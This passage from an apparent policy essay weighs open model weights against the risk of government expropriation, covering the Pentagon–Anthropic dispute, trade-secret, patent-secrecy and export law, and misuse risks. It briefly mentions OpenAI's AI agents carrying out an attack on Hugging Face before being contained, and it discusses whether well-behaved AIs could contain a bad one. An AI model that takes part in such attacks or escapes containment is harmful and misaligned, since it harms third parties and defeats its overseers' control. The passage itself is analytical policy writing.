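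The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led people to defend open weights as protection from the government. In early March 2026, as news of the supply chain designation was breaking, Ball told Lambert that people would come to depend on advanced AI for much of their daily lives, and that the government would want to control it for good and bad reasons. He said people therefore needed an insurance policy, and that "open weight is the insurance policy". He thought nationalising the frontier laboratories could be among the most tyrannical acts in American history, but he did not expect the government to do it.

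Ball also reported that foreign officials feared an American president might switch off public services that ran on closed American models, perhaps in a quarrel over trade. He expected the dispute to increase that fear and make some American companies share it. A business that holds its own copy of a model does not have to worry that an order to the developer will cut it off, as happened to Fable's customers in June.

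He was less confident that anyone would supply good enough open models. Ball expected the best closed models to pull further ahead over the next five years because their developers had more chips, data and skilled staff, and could use their own AI to improve the next version. Lambert doubted that companies would keep giving away models that might eventually cost close to a trillion dollars to build. They discussed whether national wealth funds, pension funds or a group of large companies could pay instead. The Free Press reports that in June Ball joined OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

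Grogan draws almost the opposite lesson from the same dispute. He argues that open weights strengthen a government because it can run the model on its own computers, without a supplier's usage policy or the fear that the supplier will withdraw the model. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have used the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without Anthropic's help, even if the licence forbade it.

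The two arguments are compatible. Open weights make it harder for a government to deny AI to other people, which is Ball's concern, and also for a developer to deny it to the government. A state that can download what it wants has less reason to expropriate anyone. But people who oppose nationalisation because they fear what the state would do with AI may gain little from this, since the state would still have the AI.

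By July the public argument was mostly about competition and regulation. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from restricting open models, and thinks the concern was reasonable after what had happened to Fable. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run them.

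Governments can limit the use of open models without seizing them. Amodei cites reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. After the release of Kimi K3, the White House turned to trade and sanctions powers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that the government complained about smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American models, not about the publication of weights. A hobbyist could ignore a ban fairly easily, but a bank or a cloud company could not, so open weights protect individuals better than they protect large businesses.

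### What the law protects

American law treats unpublished technical information as property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned test data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use one company's data when it assessed a competitor's product, and release some of the data to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government could owe compensation for data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality.

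Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 law, because it knew the terms and chose to apply anyway. Congress might take the same approach to AI by requiring developers to hand over weights or methods as a condition of a licence. In 2015 the Court limited this reasoning in a case about raisin growers whom the government had required to surrender part of their crop. It held that selling ordinary produce was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property, and noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A government that wanted weights in exchange for a licence would have to argue that frontier models are more like pesticides than raisins.

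A trade secret stops being one when its owner publishes it. If a company has released its weights and methods, it generally cannot demand compensation for the loss of their secrecy. Publication therefore reduces both what a government can gain from expropriation and what it has to pay. If officials mainly want the data centres, the lower compensation could make a takeover more attractive. A patent owner keeps the exclusive right to an invention after publishing it, but the US government can use the invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable payment.

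The government also has some power to prevent publication. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence or other designated agency believes disclosure would harm national security. This applies even to research the government did not fund. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation, but those who publish anyway may lose their patent rights and face up to two years in prison. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. An AI developer can avoid the system by not applying for a patent.

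Officials cannot simply classify a private company's model either, because the main executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A company may therefore lose the freedom to publish a model it develops under a military contract, but it usually keeps that freedom if it uses its own money.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the openness of technical information. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called restricted data for information about the design of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no government funding. No American law treats AI research this way.

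The one famous attempt to enforce the nuclear rule against a publisher shows the rule's limits. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A law that made advanced AI methods born secret would probably face a constitutional challenge, and it could not withdraw anything already public. It could, however, stop a developer from trying to prevent seizure by publishing its next model.

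Export law currently gives publishers more protection. American export rules generally exempt software and technical information that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful models, but it exempted open ones. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the whole rule. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights at launch, the Commerce Department would probably have had no power to issue its June order, or at least no practical way to enforce it. But a company that published a model to escape an order already in force might face prosecution.

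### What publication costs

Anthropic withdrew Fable from every user, which nobody could do with an open model. Amodei's main objection to publishing the most capable models is that their developers can no longer monitor how people use them, maintain safeguards or take them back. A government could not easily seize control of such a model for the same reasons, so a developer that publishes a model to protect it from seizure also gives up these controls.

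The danger depends on what the model can do. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he opposes a general ban. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed against such misuse depend on attackers not having the model's weights.

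Nvidia replied that criminals can misuse closed systems too, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories of the July letter added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The attack on Hugging Face that month partly supports them, since OpenAI's agents ran on closed models. But OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what they had done. If thousands of people had been running copies of the same model, no single company could have stopped them all.

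Publication also leaves less time for safety work. If open models are four months behind the leading developer and it pauses for six, anyone will be able to download an equally good model two months before the pause ends. If the leader publishes its own weights, it has almost no lead to use for that work, and the racing model suggests it will then take more risks.

Openness also weakens the hope that well-behaved AIs would contain a bad one. Bostrom pointed out that openness encourages developers to build on the same code, so their systems might all share the same hidden flaw.

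He thought that publishing early would do much less harm. If the most dangerous systems are still far off, the methods that a developer releases today would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore be open now and become secretive later. But a company that can stop publishing has made no binding promise to share, and if it stops, it loses the protection that openness gave it against expropriation just as its work becomes worth seizing. OpenAI began with openness as part of its identity and now keeps its best models closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, but did not publish those of Muse Spark when it released the model in April 2026.

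A company might try to deter expropriation by arranging for its newest weights to become public automatically if a government seized the company. The threat would deter only officials who knew about it, and those officials could try to disable the mechanism before the seizure. If the mechanism worked, it would release the company's most dangerous model during a political crisis, with no time to test what people might do with it.

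A narrower kind of openness avoids most of these drawbacks. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that governments should publish their methods for keeping AI under control but keep secret what makes it powerful, so that even rivals would be less likely to lose control of their systems. The essay acknowledges that some methods improve both safety and performance, and that a developer would have to remove details from these or accept a small loss from publishing them. Bostrom also favoured sharing safety techniques, provided that doing so did not reveal too much else. Sharing only safety methods would do little to prevent expropriation, because the weights, the chips and the most valuable methods would stay with the developer.

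Whether publishing a powerful model is worth the risk depends on how bad expropriation would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication cuts the chance of expropriation from 30 to 15 percent, and that expropriation would lower the value of the future from 0.7 to 0.6, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0. Reducing the chance of expropriation then adds 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.015, to the expected value of the future. An increase of just over 2 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would cancel that gain. If expropriation would instead lower the value to 0.2, it would take an increase of almost 11 points to cancel the gain.
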